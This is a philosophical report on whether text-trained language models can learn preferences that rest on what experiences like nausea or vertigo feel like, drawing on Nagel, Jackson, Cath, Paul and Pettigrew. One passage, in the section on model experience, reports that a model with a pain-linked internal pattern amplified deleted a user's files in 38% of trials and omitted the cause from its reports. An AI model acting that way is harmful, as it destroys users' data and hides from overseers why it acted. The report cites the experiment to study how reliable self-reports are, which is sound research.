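# Can preferences grounded in lived experience be learned from text alone?

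## The question and the argument to be tested

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn what people prefer from what people write, choose and rate. Some of those preferences rest on what an experience is like. For example, a patient who has had both nausea and vertigo (the false sense that one's body or the room is moving) must choose between two drugs. They would treat her illness equally well, but one causes a day of nausea and the other a day of vertigo. She chooses the nausea because she remembers both and the vertigo was worse. A language model's training text contains thousands of reports of each, from medical papers, patient forums and novels, but the model has presumably felt neither. The question is whether it can still learn her preference from text.

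In *Dizziness in a tertiary neurological department*, nausea accompanied dizziness in 102 of 211 hospitalised patients, so people who can compare the two are easy to find. Researchers have also measured how bad such states are. Among people taking iron preparations in *The quality of life and work productivity*, those with nausea averaged 0.67 on a quality-of-life scale on which 1 is full health, and those without it averaged 0.83. *Neurological Symptoms in Palliative Care Patients* reports a questionnaire study in which dizziness and vertigo were the most burdensome symptom. A model can train on all of this text, but it would not settle the patient's choice, since the figures come from different groups and different questionnaires. A reader who had never felt sick also would not learn what nausea feels like from the figure 0.67.

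### Preferences that rest on experience

A state is a phenomenal experience if there is something it is like to be in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry lists as examples perceptions such as tasting liquorice, bodily sensations such as an itch or feeling dizzy, emotions such as grief, and moods such as boredom. Philosophers disagree about whether thoughts also belong on the list. Strong desires often come with a feeling of being pulled, though weak ones may come with no feeling.

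Phenomenal knowledge is knowing what an experience is like. It covers more than valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. Nausea and a toothache might be equally unpleasant, but anyone who has had both can tell them apart.

An experience-based preference is one that a person holds because of how the options feel. By contrast, a shopper can prefer the lower of two prices from the price tags alone, and a driver can prefer the shorter of two routes from a map, without having experienced either option. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to imagine changing only how the options feel. If a pill removed the unpleasantness of vertigo and changed nothing else, a patient who had avoided vertigo would presumably stop avoiding it, which would mean her preference was experience-based. If she would still avoid it because she might fall and break a hip, someone who has never been dizzy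 can fully understand her reason.

Real choices usually mix the two. Health researchers study them with discrete choice experiments, in which patients repeatedly pick between imagined treatments and the researchers work out from the picks how much each feature counts. In one such experiment, *Patient preferences for adherence to treatment for osteoarthritis*, switching from taking a drug when required to taking it daily lowered the odds that a patient would continue it by 10%. A risk of heartburn, reflux or stomach ulcers lowered them by 24%, and a risk of high blood pressure or of heart, kidney or liver problems by 91%. The daily schedule is close to the shorter route, because a person can understand it from a calendar. People fear organ damage mainly for what it does to the rest of their lives. Heartburn is nearer to the patient's case because the sensation itself is unpleasant, though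 the experiment grouped it with ulcers, which are also dangerous. In *Trade-offs between overall survival and side effects*, Bullen, Ryan and colleagues (2024) came nearer still by asking people with breast cancer to weigh survival against grades of fatigue, nausea and diarrhoea. It is hard to see how anyone would weigh those without some idea of what they are like.

### How a language model comes by preferences

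Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. Repeating this over an enormous body of text makes the model good at continuing all kinds of sentences, including those in which people complain, recommend and compare. A model that continues reviews well must have learned a good deal about what reviewers like.

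The second stage, post-training, turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Much of it relies on human feedback. People choose between outputs or rate them, and developers adjust the model towards the outputs people favoured. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes both stages. The company pretrained the model on public web text, other public and private datasets, and text from other models, then post-trained it towards the conduct set out in a written constitution. Paid workers, who have bodily experiences, in some cases including seasickness, helped to improve Anthropic's models by, among other things, selecting the outputs they preferred.

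Few leading models now learn from text alone. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists text, code, images, audio and video as pretraining data, and human-preference data as part of post-training. Google's training summary for Gemini (2026) gives the same list. "Text alone" is therefore a limiting case, useful because it is simple. Pictures and sound may bring a model closer to some experiences, such as the look of a ripe mango. They do less for others, such as smells or seasickness, because the listed data include nothing from the nose, the stomach or the inner ear.

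### Predicting, understanding and sharing

AI researchers use the phrase "learning human preferences" loosely. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023), a review of training on human feedback, lists inconsistent definitions of "preferences" and "values" among the field's open problems. In its example, some of the qualities that make a summary "better" hold for every reader while others are matters of taste in style and tone, and researchers often blur the two. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues reviewed 172 papers on getting AI systems to act in line with human values. They found that definitions of the task varied, were often shallow and were sometimes missing.

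Learning a preference can mean at least three things. Predicting a preference means correctly saying what a person or group would choose, or how they would rate something. Understanding it means grasping why people hold it, well enough to extend it correctly to new cases. Sharing it means being moved by the same considerations.

Prediction is the least demanding form of learning a preference. If a clinic finds that 70 of 100 patients chose nausea over vertigo, that tally predicts the next patient's choice fairly well. But it doesn't help when the nausea would last a week, or when the vertigo would come only on turning over in bed. A person who understood the preference would have something sensible to say about both cases.

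It is harder to tell with a trained model. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts, including short stories, jokes, news articles and mathematical proofs. In every field, a model trained directly on the texts and judgments predicted the judgments better than the best explicit criteria they could find. Explicit criteria captured at least 85% of the preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. So a model can predict what readers will like partly from something nobody has managed to write down. The model may really grasp what makes a story gripping, or it may use some regularity that happens to go along with gripping stories. We cannot determine which from its success on more stories of the same kind.

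People also predict the preferences of others whose experiences they haven't shared. In *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy*, physicians judged which treatments HIV patients would prefer, and their answers closely matched the patients' own choices. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the physicians treat such patients and have been ill themselves, and because one of the treatment features was life expectancy, which anyone can value without having had HIV.

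There is more disagreement about what understanding requires. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) reserves "strong" alignment for systems with causal models of the world and of other agents, which let them infer what people intend and what an action will lead to. It argues that the language models of the time lacked these causal models. By this standard, understanding the patient means knowing what vertigo does to her and what she would do to avoid it, and the standard does not obviously require having been dizzy.

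A person can also understand a preference without sharing it. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, report that they feel pain but are not distressed by it, and they often do nothing to protect themselves. Such a person might understand why another patient wants an anaesthetic without wanting one themselves. It is also possible to share a preference without being able to predict or understand it. Babies like sweet things, as adults do, but cannot predict or explain anyone's choice of food.

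Language models show something like preferences of their own. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models choices between tasks and required them to carry out the tasks they picked. The models tended to choose technical jobs over real-estate work and explaining concepts over giving relationship advice, and they favoured well-written prompts. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. A human editor may also like a well-written brief, but the two choices can have different causes, so they do not establish that the model shares the editor's preference. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), which compares models' choices with their statements, cautions that researchers still dispute what it takes for a model to have preferences.

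### The argument

The case for saying that experience-based preferences are out of a text-trained model's reach runs as follows.

1. Some preferences depend on what an experience is like.
2. One can know what an experience is like only by having that experience or one close to it.
3. A model trained on text has had neither.
4. To learn a preference, one must know what it depends on.

So a model trained on text cannot learn these preferences.

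Premises 2 and 3 imply that the model does not know what nausea or vertigo is like. By premise 1, the patient's choice depends on this, so premise 4 rules out learning it. The conclusion does not apply to prices or routes.

Few people would deny premise 1 except illusionists, philosophers who hold that phenomenal experience only seems to exist. They would have to restate it in terms of how things seem to the patient, but most of the argument could still hold. Premise 2 is much more controversial, and philosophers have debated it mainly through the story of Mary, a scientist who knows everything physical about colour but has never seen any. The premise is also vague, because "or one close to it" leaves open how similar the experience must be. Somebody who has been badly seasick, for example, probably has a fair idea of vertigo.

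Whether premise 4 is true depends on what "learn" means. If it means predicting the preference, the premise looks false, since the clinic's tally can be used to predict choices without any knowledge of what vertigo is like. If it means sharing the preference, the premise looks close to a truism, since being moved by what vertigo is like seems to require knowing what it is like. If it means understanding the preference, the answer is unclear. Extending the patient's preference to a week of nausea may require phenomenal knowledge, or it may require only enough knowledge of what nausea does to people, what they compare it to and what they give up to escape it.

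"Know" is also ambiguous. Anyone can know that the patient minds the spinning, and in that sense know what her preference depends on. Premise 2 uses a more demanding sense, in which one must know the spinning as she knows it. The argument works only if premise 4 is also true in that sense, and the argument's defenders have to show that it is.

### Whether models have experiences

Premise 3 is in dispute. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the probability that some AI system already had subjective experience was 1%, but a minority gave much higher estimates, which raised the mean to 12%. The median estimate for 2034 was 25%. AI systems have changed a great deal since the survey. Some prominent researchers go further. For example, *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious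 AI* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that AI systems that handle images as well as text already have subjective experience.

Judgements about whether language models are conscious depend a lot on which theory of consciousness one starts from. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 theories and perspectives with expert ratings on 206 indicators, from a system's chemistry to its representation of itself. Overall, the evidence weighed against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and under some of the perspectives it favoured consciousness.

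Asking the models does not help much. In Anthropic's interviews with Claude Opus 5, 96.9% of responses included a warning that its self-reports are unreliable. Experiments give some reason to take the warning seriously. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with pain in several open models. One of them, Qwen2.5-32B, then chose to delete a user's files in 38% of trials, and none of its reports after those choices named pain. It is unknown whether the pattern involves any feeling. But if a state can change a model's behavior without appearing in its reports, a model's statement that it feels nothing is poor evidence of whether it feels anything.

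Premise 3 requires only that models have had nothing close to nausea or vertigo, not that they have no experiences at all. A conscious model with no stomach or inner ear might well meet that condition. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, could object that the right internal organisation would be enough to produce nausea or vertigo. But the functionalist definition of pain in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science includes bodily injury as the cause and groaning and pulling away as effects, and a system that only takes in and puts out text has neither.

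If premise 3 were false, the argument would fail for the models concerned, but that would not show whether text can substitute for experience. To address that question, this report assumes for the sake of argument that premise 3 is true.

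## Whether an experience can be known from descriptions

According to premise 2, one can know what an experience is like only by having that experience or one close to it. C. D. Broad held a version of this view in 1925, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the knowledge argument. He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who could perceive the structure of atoms. The archangel could work out what ammonia would do to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it. But Broad thought the archangel could not work out that ammonia would smell, or what it would smell like, without having smelled it or been told. The exception for being told matters here because language models are trained on text that includes many descriptions of smells.

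### Nagel's bat

Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, turned the idea into an argument about minds very different from ours. Most bats find their way by sonar, sending out high-pitched shrieks and detecting the echoes. In outline, he reasoned like this:

1. If an organism is conscious, there is something it is like to be that organism.
2. Facts about what it is like belong to a point of view, and to conceive of them one must take up that point of view, at least roughly.
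3. People take up other points of view by imagination, which gets its material from their own experience.
4. Bat sonar works unlike any human sense, and we have no reason to think it feels like anything we can experience or imagine.

People can form only a general idea of what it is like to be a bat. They can say that sonar is a kind of three-dimensional forward perception, and that bats probably feel some version of pain, fear and hunger. But someone who imagines hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in their mouth learns only what it would be like for them to behave like a bat.

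How well an experience can be known from descriptions is a matter of degree. Nagel thought that people can often take up one another's points of view, but that this gets harder the more they differ. In a footnote he wrote that some blind people detect objects by clicking with their mouths or tapping a cane, and that someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like.

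Nagel put no such limit on knowledge of brains and behaviour, and wrote that intelligent Martians might learn more about the human brain than we ever will. Herbert Feigl had gone further in 1958, when he imagined a Martian who has no compassion or piety but can predict everything people will do and say at a commemoration of the armistice. Feigl simply assumed that human behaviour is fully predictable from physical facts, which lets his Martian predict people's responses without sharing any of the feelings behind them.

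### Jackson's Mary

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson published the knowledge argument in 1982 and defended it in 1986. Sobrado (2025), in *Conversation with Frank Jackson*, puts the number of research papers on it at more than a thousand. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from a black-and-white screen. She specialises in vision and knows every physical fact about what happens when people look at ripe tomatoes or the sky and call them "red" or "blue". One day she leaves the room and sees a tomato. Jackson argued:

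1. Before her release, Mary has all the physical information about human colour vision.
2. On seeing red, she learns something about human colour vision that she did not know before.
3. So some information is not physical.

If he was right, physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical, is false. In the 1986 paper he stressed that Mary learns what other people had been experiencing all along when they looked at tomatoes.

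He also described Fred, who sees two colours where everyone else sees one red. However much researchers learn about Fred's brain, they don't find out what the extra colour is like for him. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare includes a sequel in which surgeons transplant Fred's visual system into someone else, who then knows more about Fred than anyone did before.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* divides the argument into the claim that physical knowledge is not enough for phenomenal knowledge and the inference that physicalism is false. Only the claim bears on premise 2, and one can accept it without the inference. Suppose John is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John. He may know that John is in Amsterdam and still not know that he himself is. When he finds out, he gains knowledge, but arguably he learns no new fact.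 Most physicalists say something similar about Mary. Nagel also thought it would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism is false, and said only that we do not yet understand how it could be true.

Mary has both advantages and disadvantages compared with a text-trained model. She has complete physical information, which no body of text provides. But that information includes only what can be stated without irreducibly mental terms, so it leaves out remarks such as "red is a warm, angry colour", which are common in ordinary text. Mary also has a body and has seen greys, eaten meals and stubbed her toe, whereas the model, if we assume premise 3, has done none of these things.

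### Ranking colours from inside the room

Suppose someone asks Mary, before her release, to rank red, blue, green and yellow by how much people like them. If researchers have already run surveys, she can do this easily, because a record of which colored cards people pick is physical information, which she already has.

In the harder version, Mary has no surveys. She still knows how light of each wavelength acts on the eye and brain, and how the brain then moves the muscles of speech to produce the sentence "The sky is blue". From this she should be able to work out what people will say when asked for their favourite colour. The calculation would be very long, but she would get the ranking right without having seen any of the colours.

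Mary's predictions may go wrong if the look of red is something non-physical that influences what people say, because the physical account would then omit a cause. Interactionist dualists, who hold that mind and body are distinct and affect each other, could take this view. Jackson could not have taken it in 1982, because he then believed that qualia, the felt qualities of experience, have no physical effects. On his view, Mary lacked a fact about red that made no difference to which card anyone picked up. Even if the interactionists are right, she could still rank the colours once she had the surveys.

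Other philosophers have disagreed with Jackson about what Mary lacks, and it is worth checking each answer against the ranking.

Daniel Dennett holds that Mary, who learned every physical fact about colour in a black-and-white room, would learn nothing on first seeing colour. He argues that people think otherwise because they underestimate what knowing every physical fact would involve. Suppose her captors try to trick her by greeting her with a blue banana. In one version of the story, she scans her own brain, finds it in the state that blue things produce in other people, and isn't fooled. The best objection is that Mary identifies the colour while looking at it, when she forms beliefs about how blue looks that she could not have formed in the room. To show that she already knew, Dennett would have to show that complete physical knowledge necessarily gives her the ability to imagine blue.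 That is doubtful, since it seems that a scientist with no visual system could have the same knowledge. If Dennett is right, Mary can rank the colours. But his reply depends on her knowing every physical fact, so it does little to show that a large collection of text would be enough.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that Mary gains an ability, as when someone learns to swim, rather than learning a new fact. Nemirow identified knowing what an experience is like with knowing how to imagine it, and Lewis added remembering and recognising it. Earl Conee objected that a Mary with no visual imagination would surely know what red is like while staring at a tomato, even though she couldn't picture red. Nemirow replied that without imagination she may lack the knowledge too. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, responds that Nemirow shows only that the knowledge and the abilities normally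 go together. In *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* (2009), Sam Coleman argues that phenomenal knowledge cannot consist in these abilities, because one needs that knowledge to acquire them.

The ability to imagine colours would affect the ranking more than anything else Mary might lack. Lewis's 1983 list of abilities includes predicting one's own behaviour "by imaginative experiments". A sighted person who wonders whether a mustard sofa would look good against a violet wall can picture the two together and notice her reaction. If her tastes are ordinary, she also learns something about other people's. Mary cannot do this, but she loses only a shortcut, because she can calculate the answer from her complete physical knowledge. A language model cannot make that calculation. For a combination that nobody has written about, it must generalise from what people wrote about similar ones,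 and the ability hypothesis does not settle how well this works.

**Acquaintance.** Conee thinks Mary becomes acquainted with red, much as one gets to know a city by visiting it, and gains no facts or abilities. Cath has a good objection to this. On seeing the tomato, Mary might say that she had always wondered what it was like to see red, and that now she knows. To wonder is to have a question, so if Mary has stopped wondering, she has presumably found the answer, and an answer is something one can state or at least think. On Conee's view, Mary could already have known how people rank colors, because how much they like blue is a fact and he thinks she was missing no facts.

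A person can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is, though both are Venus. Brian Loar thought that Mary, similarly, gains a new concept of something she already knew of. In the room she had only scientific concepts of the experience of red. Seeing the tomato gives her a concept that she applies by recognising the experience. The main difficulty is that the two ways of thinking of Venus correspond to two properties, visibility in the morning and visibility in the evening. Critics such as David Chalmers and Stephen White argue that if Mary's new concept also works through a property of its own, that property would be non-physical. Loar answered that the concept picks out the experience directly, with no further property involved. Some critics reply that this leaves out the way an experience is present to the person thinking about it. Derek Ball objects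 on different grounds, arguing that Mary could possess such concepts even without a community of speakers around her, according to Nida-Rümelin and O Conaill (2019) in *Notes to Qualia*.

If Loar is right, Mary can still rank the colours by how much people like them, because the ranking is a fact she can learn without seeing colour. She can know that people like blue best, but she cannot think "they like *this* best" with the look of blue in mind.

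Jackson later gave up his conclusion. By 1995 he had come to think that if qualia had no effects, nobody could know about them, so something in the argument had to be wrong. In *Postscript on Qualia* (1998), he denied that his earlier considerations gave any reason to think that Mary learns something new about how things are. In *Mind and Illusion* (2003), he described the story as a way to make vivid the claim that one cannot deduce how colours look from the physical facts, a claim he by then rejected. He had adopted representationalism, the view that to have an experience is to represent the world as being a certain way, and he thought physicalists could explain such representing. But he had also come to agree with Lewis and Nemirow that Mary gains abilities by seeing red that her lessons had not given her.

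Most parties to the dispute, including the later Jackson, accept that Mary gets something from seeing the tomato that descriptions did not provide. This supports premise 2 well, at least for colours. But none of them has to say that she would get the ranking wrong, so premise 4 is hard to accept if learning a preference means predicting it.

The ranking is in one respect an easier test for Mary than for a text-trained model. Mary has never seen blue, but when she reads that people find it pleasant, she knows from her meals and music what finding something pleasant is like. The model would have to learn even what liking is from descriptions. It could still reproduce the order, but this is a reason not to assume that it understands the order as well as Mary does.

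### Having an experience and knowing which one it is

When Mary sees the tomato, she has a new experience and at the same time learns that it is the one other people have when they look at tomatoes. Martine Nida-Rümelin separated the two with a character called Marianna, who also grows up in a black-and-white room. Before her release, Marianna moves into a room with abstract paintings and arbitrarily coloured chairs and tables, but no yellow bananas or pictures of the sky. There she looks at red, blue, green and yellow slides and wonders which one matches the colour most people see in a clear daytime sky. She may guess the red one, and she finds out whether she is right only when she leaves and sees the sky.

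While she is among the coloured furniture, Marianna knows what it is like to see blue, and she may even like the blue slide best. But her new experiences don't help her say whether people prefer blue to yellow, because she doesn't know which slide either word refers to. She can answer if she has read the same surveys as Mary. Otherwise she can only report her own favourite, by pointing to it. Mary, in the original room, can rank the colour names by popularity, but if someone slipped the four slides under her door, she would need her instruments to tell which was the most popular.

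The same separation can arise with vertigo. A woman who once spent a night with the room spinning, but never learned a name for it, could read a whole forum of vertigo patients without being sure that they were describing what she had felt. If they said they would rather have nausea than vertigo, she would be unable to connect their preference to her own experience, even though it was the relevant one. A language model has the connections she lacks, because it can associate "vertigo" in its training text with turning over in bed, inner ear disorders, falls, and the choices that patients make. These connections are more useful for predicting those choices than a single unnamed experience.

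### What testimony can teach

Lewis thought that nobody can learn what a new experience is like from being told about it, however thorough the lessons. The philosopher L. A. Paul agrees and applies the point to major life choices. Faulkner, in *Communicating your point of view*, gives the example that one arguably can't learn what childbirth is like simply by reading someone's birth story.

But people write such stories, and others read them hoping to learn from them. *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony* (Cath, 2018) treats this as a puzzle. Karl Marlantes, who fought in Vietnam, wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people thinking of enlisting and for the politicians who might send them. The philosopher Nancy Sherman has never been to war, but she has interviewed hundreds of veterans. It would be strange to insist that she knows nothing about what war is like.

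Cath's solution begins with grammar. To know when a play starts is to know the answer to a question, and one person can pass the answer to another by saying it. Knowing what war is like also involves knowing answers to a question, and people can pass those on too. Usually, though, we expect more of someone who "knows what it's like". We expect her to be able to call the feeling to mind and recognise it. Cath therefore distinguishes three grades of knowledge:

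- **Gold:** she knows that war feels a certain way, and her idea of that feeling comes from attending to her own experiences of war.
- **Silver:** she has not been to war, and her idea of the feeling comes from attending to experiences of her own that resemble it in relevant respects.
- **Bronze:** she knows that war feels that way, but not by drawing on any such experience. She may have read it, for example.

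Testimony can supply bronze knowledge directly, but it can only help a person reach silver knowledge. Cath's example is an ambulance officer who has treated people in shock and seen terrible injuries. By reading Marlantes or Sherman, she can learn which parts of her work resemble combat and use her memories of them to imagine the rest.

Bronze knowledge also comes in degrees. Cath compares two people who have studied combat only from the outside. One has read about the guilt and shame, and the other has also read about the camaraderie and elation. The second knows more about what war is like. She is also better placed to understand soldiers' preferences. If a veteran misses combat and wants to go back, the first reader would be baffled, but the elation the second has read about explains at least part of the veteran's wish. This counts against premise 4 even when learning a preference means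 understanding it, because here a description is enough to extend the preference to a case that would otherwise make no sense.

One might object that this is only knowledge *about* an experience and leaves out the feeling itself. Nagel ended by suggesting that philosophers develop an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences to beings who cannot have them. He thought comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" were of little use, but that structural features of perception might be easier to convey. Someone explaining sight to a person blind from birth would eventually reach something they could not convey, though much later than one might expect.

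Even if Nagel is right that descriptions cannot fully convey an experience, they seem able to convey much of what matters to a preference. A patient can rank vertigo as worse than nausea. She can also say how long an attack lasts, whether it gets easier to bear, and what she would give up to avoid the next one. Her words may not convey what the spinning feels like. Whether anyone needs to know that to understand her choice depends on whether the feeling affects the choice in a way her other reports do not capture.

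### How similar an earlier experience must be

Premise 2 allows for knowledge gained from "an experience close to it", which is roughly what Cath means by silver. How close it has to be depends partly on the experience. Conee described a woman called Martha who has seen burgundy red and fire red but never cherry red, which lies midway between them. The shades she has seen are very close to cherry red, and she is so good at visualising intermediate shades that she can imagine it from a single sentence about where it lies.

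For larger gaps, Cath borrows the idea of imaginative scaffolding from the philosopher Amy Kind. A person starts from experiences she has had and adds, removes and alters parts until she arrives at something like the one she has not had. Nagel considered this procedure for imagining a bat's experience and said it would fail. The two views are compatible because scaffolding depends on shared parts. Most adults have had some of the smaller experiences that make up war, parenthood and life in a new country, such as fear, tiredness and boredom, but humans may have had no experience that shares enough with sonar.

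Some experiences may have no parts, and Kind and other philosophers discuss whether simple sensations, such as seeing red, are like this. If they are, scaffolding from other experiences cannot help us imagine them, and the intuition about Mary is correct for a reason that does not apply to war or parenthood. Vertigo seems to fall in between. It has recognisable parts, including apparent motion, unsteadiness and often sickness, and anyone who has stepped off a playground roundabout too quickly has felt most of them. The smell of ammonia is harder to imagine from other experiences.

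Living through a similar event does not guarantee a similar experience. In another of Cath's examples, Marama, who is not claustrophobic, has been caving but may still not know what caving is like for Bill, who is claustrophobic. In 2017 an Australian charity gave chief executives virtual-reality headsets that simulated homelessness, and critics pointed out that the executives knew the simulation would soon end. Having an experience doesn't guarantee good knowledge of it either. Someone with severe aphantasia, the inability to form mental images, may have been in a room many times and still be worse at imagining it than a person with vivid imagery who has only seen a photograph.

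Lewis allowed one exception to this. He thought that if surgery or magic put a person's brain into the state of someone who had smelled a skunk, that person would know what skunks smell like without ever having encountered one. In his view, this knowledge depends on what a person can now imagine and recognise, and experience is merely the best way to acquire those abilities. Premise 2 is therefore too strong. A more defensible version is that, in normal circumstances, nobody can imagine or recognise a simple sensation without having had it or one very like it. People may be able to imagine or recognise a complex experience they haven't had, but only if they have had some of its parts.

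If premise 3 is true, a text-trained model has had none of the component experiences, whereas Mary could at least start from having seen grey and stubbed her toe. However much the model reads, it can gain only bronze knowledge, unless training has somehow changed it in the way Lewis's surgeon changed his patient.

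## Whether an experience one has not had can be valued

The patient in the opening example had felt both nausea and vertigo. Suppose a second patient must choose between the same two drugs but has felt only nausea. L. A. Paul argues that someone in her position cannot rationally choose by how the options would feel, because she cannot tell what the unfamiliar one would be worth to her. If Paul is right, premise 4 (that to learn a preference one must know what it depends on) looks much stronger. A model that has only read about both states would be in a worse position than the second patient.

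### Paul's argument

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can change a person. An epistemic transformation teaches them what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way. A first taste of durian, an Asian fruit that some people love and others find nauseating, does this. A personal transformation changes their core preferences or what it is like to be them. Having a first child usually does both.

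Paul is interested in choices based on subjective value, which is what an outcome is worth to a person because of what it is like to live through it. According to Bykvist's (2015) review of her book, both titled *Transformative Experience*, Paul means more than pleasure and pain, since a rich experience also includes beliefs, emotions and desires. She sets aside other reasons for choosing. For example, a king who wants a child because he needs an heir can choose rationally without knowing what fatherhood is like.

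Decision theory, the standard account of rational choice, has a person multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and take the option with the highest total, or expected value. Paul argues that new experiences prevent her from doing this:

1. To choose by subjective value, a person must know at least roughly what each outcome would be worth to her.
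2. She finds this out by imagining what it would be like to live through the outcome.
3. She cannot imagine an experience that is unlike any she has had.
4. So when an option leads to such an experience, she cannot rationally choose by subjective value.

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, compares a childless person to Mary, the colour scientist in the black-and-white room. Mary doesn't know whether seeing red will delight or terrify her, or how strongly. Someone about to have a first child likewise doesn't know whether she will feel elation or postnatal depression, or whether she will love her partner more or less afterwards. Babysitting teaches her how to hold a bottle, but Paul thinks it is too unlike having her own child to teach her what that will be like. She might correctly guess the value of the experience, but she would have no grounds for the guess.

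Rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown don't help. To take the option whose worst outcome is least bad, for example, the chooser still has to know how bad the worst outcomes are. Paul also thinks it doesn't help to divide the possibilities into "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting", because a person who has never tasted this salty Australian spread doesn't know how intense either state would be. She makes the same point in the book about durian, where how good or bad the experience is depends partly on how intense the taste is.

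Bykvist has a good objection to this. If an experience is valuable to someone because she likes it, then to judge its value she needs to know how much she will like it, and she can know that without knowing what it is like. Intense bitterness does not make a fruit more valuable to someone who finds it disgusting. Intensity matters only because it affects how much she likes or dislikes the experience.

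### Why the vampires' advice is not enough

In Paul's best-known example, you have a one-time chance to become a vampire. In the version from her talk *The Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014), the vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, and they are immortal, fast and strong. All your friends and relatives have become vampires, and they tell you it is the best thing that ever happened to them.

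Paul resists taking this as strong evidence, though most people would. One of her reasons is that, like Lewis, she thinks testimony cannot give people what they need to imagine a new experience. Another is that people respond differently, so you might be one of the unlucky vampires who can't stand chicken blood and have to fight an urge to attack people. In the book, she wrote that people's experiences of a new thing vary too widely for anyone to rely on testimony.

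Another difficulty is that the people giving the advice have changed. One vampire in the book is a neighbour who was a vegetarian and a Buddhist before she was bitten against her will. She now loves being a vampire, though her former self might have been horrified. Her report may be evidence that a vampire's life is good, or only that a bite changes what people enjoy.

Paul calls the problem "doubly serious" when preferences change in this way. Before the bite, a person doesn't know what she will come to want. Even if she did know, she would have to decide whether to go by her current preferences or the ones she would acquire.

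### Pettigrew's reply

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, answers that a person can treat uncertainty about how much she would value something like any other uncertainty about the world. If she has never tasted durian, she can assign a probability to loving it, just as she can to rain tomorrow, and decide accordingly.

Suppose a traveller must choose between durian, which she has never eaten, and pineapple, which she knows is worth 2 to her. Durian would be worth +10 if she loved it and −4 if she hated it. Going by what she has heard so far, she puts the chance that she would love it at 0.3. The expected value of durian is then:

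0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−4) = 3 − 2.8 = 0.2

This is less than 2, so she should choose pineapple. She then talks to some people who like and dislike most of the same foods as she does, and many of them love durian. She raises the chance to 0.6:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−4) = 6 − 1.6 = 4.4

Now she should choose durian. The two fruits are equally good choices when the chance is 3/7, or about 43%, so she only needs to know whether her chance is above or below that. She has a good reason to change her mind even though she still doesn't know what durian tastes like.

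Formally, Pettigrew divides each possible state of the world into finer ones. For a bet on a coin with Vegemite toast as the prize, "the coin lands heads" becomes "the coin lands heads and I value things in this way", "the coin lands heads and I value things in that way", and so on. A person can list these possibilities using only numbers for how much she might value the toast, without knowing what experience lies behind each number.

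The traveller cannot get the +10 and the −4 by imagining the taste, as Paul could point out, but can treat intensity as another uncertainty. If loving durian might be worth either 5 or 15, and the two are equally likely, the average is still 10 and neither answer changes. People who eat both fruits can also report how much pineapple they would give up for a portion of durian, which narrows the range. Paul thinks that for parenthood there is no reasonable way to limit the possible values and their probabilities. This seems too pessimistic about an experience that billions of people have had and a great many have described, though it is more plausible for becoming a vampire.

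Pettigrew extends the method to preferences that change. He assigns weights to a person's present and future selves and adds up their weighted ratings of each option. Suppose a woman now rates parenthood at 3 and childlessness at 6. If she had a child, she would come to rate parenthood at 8, and if she didn't, she would still rate childlessness at 6. With equal weights, parenthood scores 5.5 and childlessness scores 6. If her future self gets 70% of the weight, parenthood scores higher, at 6.5 to 6.

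The choice therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew admits that he has only made the question precise. It seems reasonable for a left-wing voter to give little weight to the right-wing person she may become. But it would be a mistake for her to turn down parenthood merely because a parent's values were far from her present ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*, Paul objected in 2022 that the method treats a person's future selves like other people whose votes have to be counted, and that it assumes an 8 from the future parent means the same as an 8 from the present non-parent.

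### Evidence from other people

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that someone who doesn't know what an experience is like may still be able to judge its value. They point out that two people can value the same experience differently. Mary might prefer sugar to salt while her prison guard prefers salt to sugar, even if each substance tastes the same to both of them. So it may be possible to learn an experience's value without learning what it is like, and they describe three ways to do so.

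Testimony is the most obvious way to learn the value of an experience one has not had. In one thought experiment, a funfair has a Mystery Closet, free to enter, in which customers undergo an extremely rare experience. Thousands have gone in, and all said afterwards that they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but given what they said, it would be rational for her to go in. People reason the same way about terrible experiences. Few readers have been tortured, but all would rightly refuse to be tortured in exchange for a couple of dollars.

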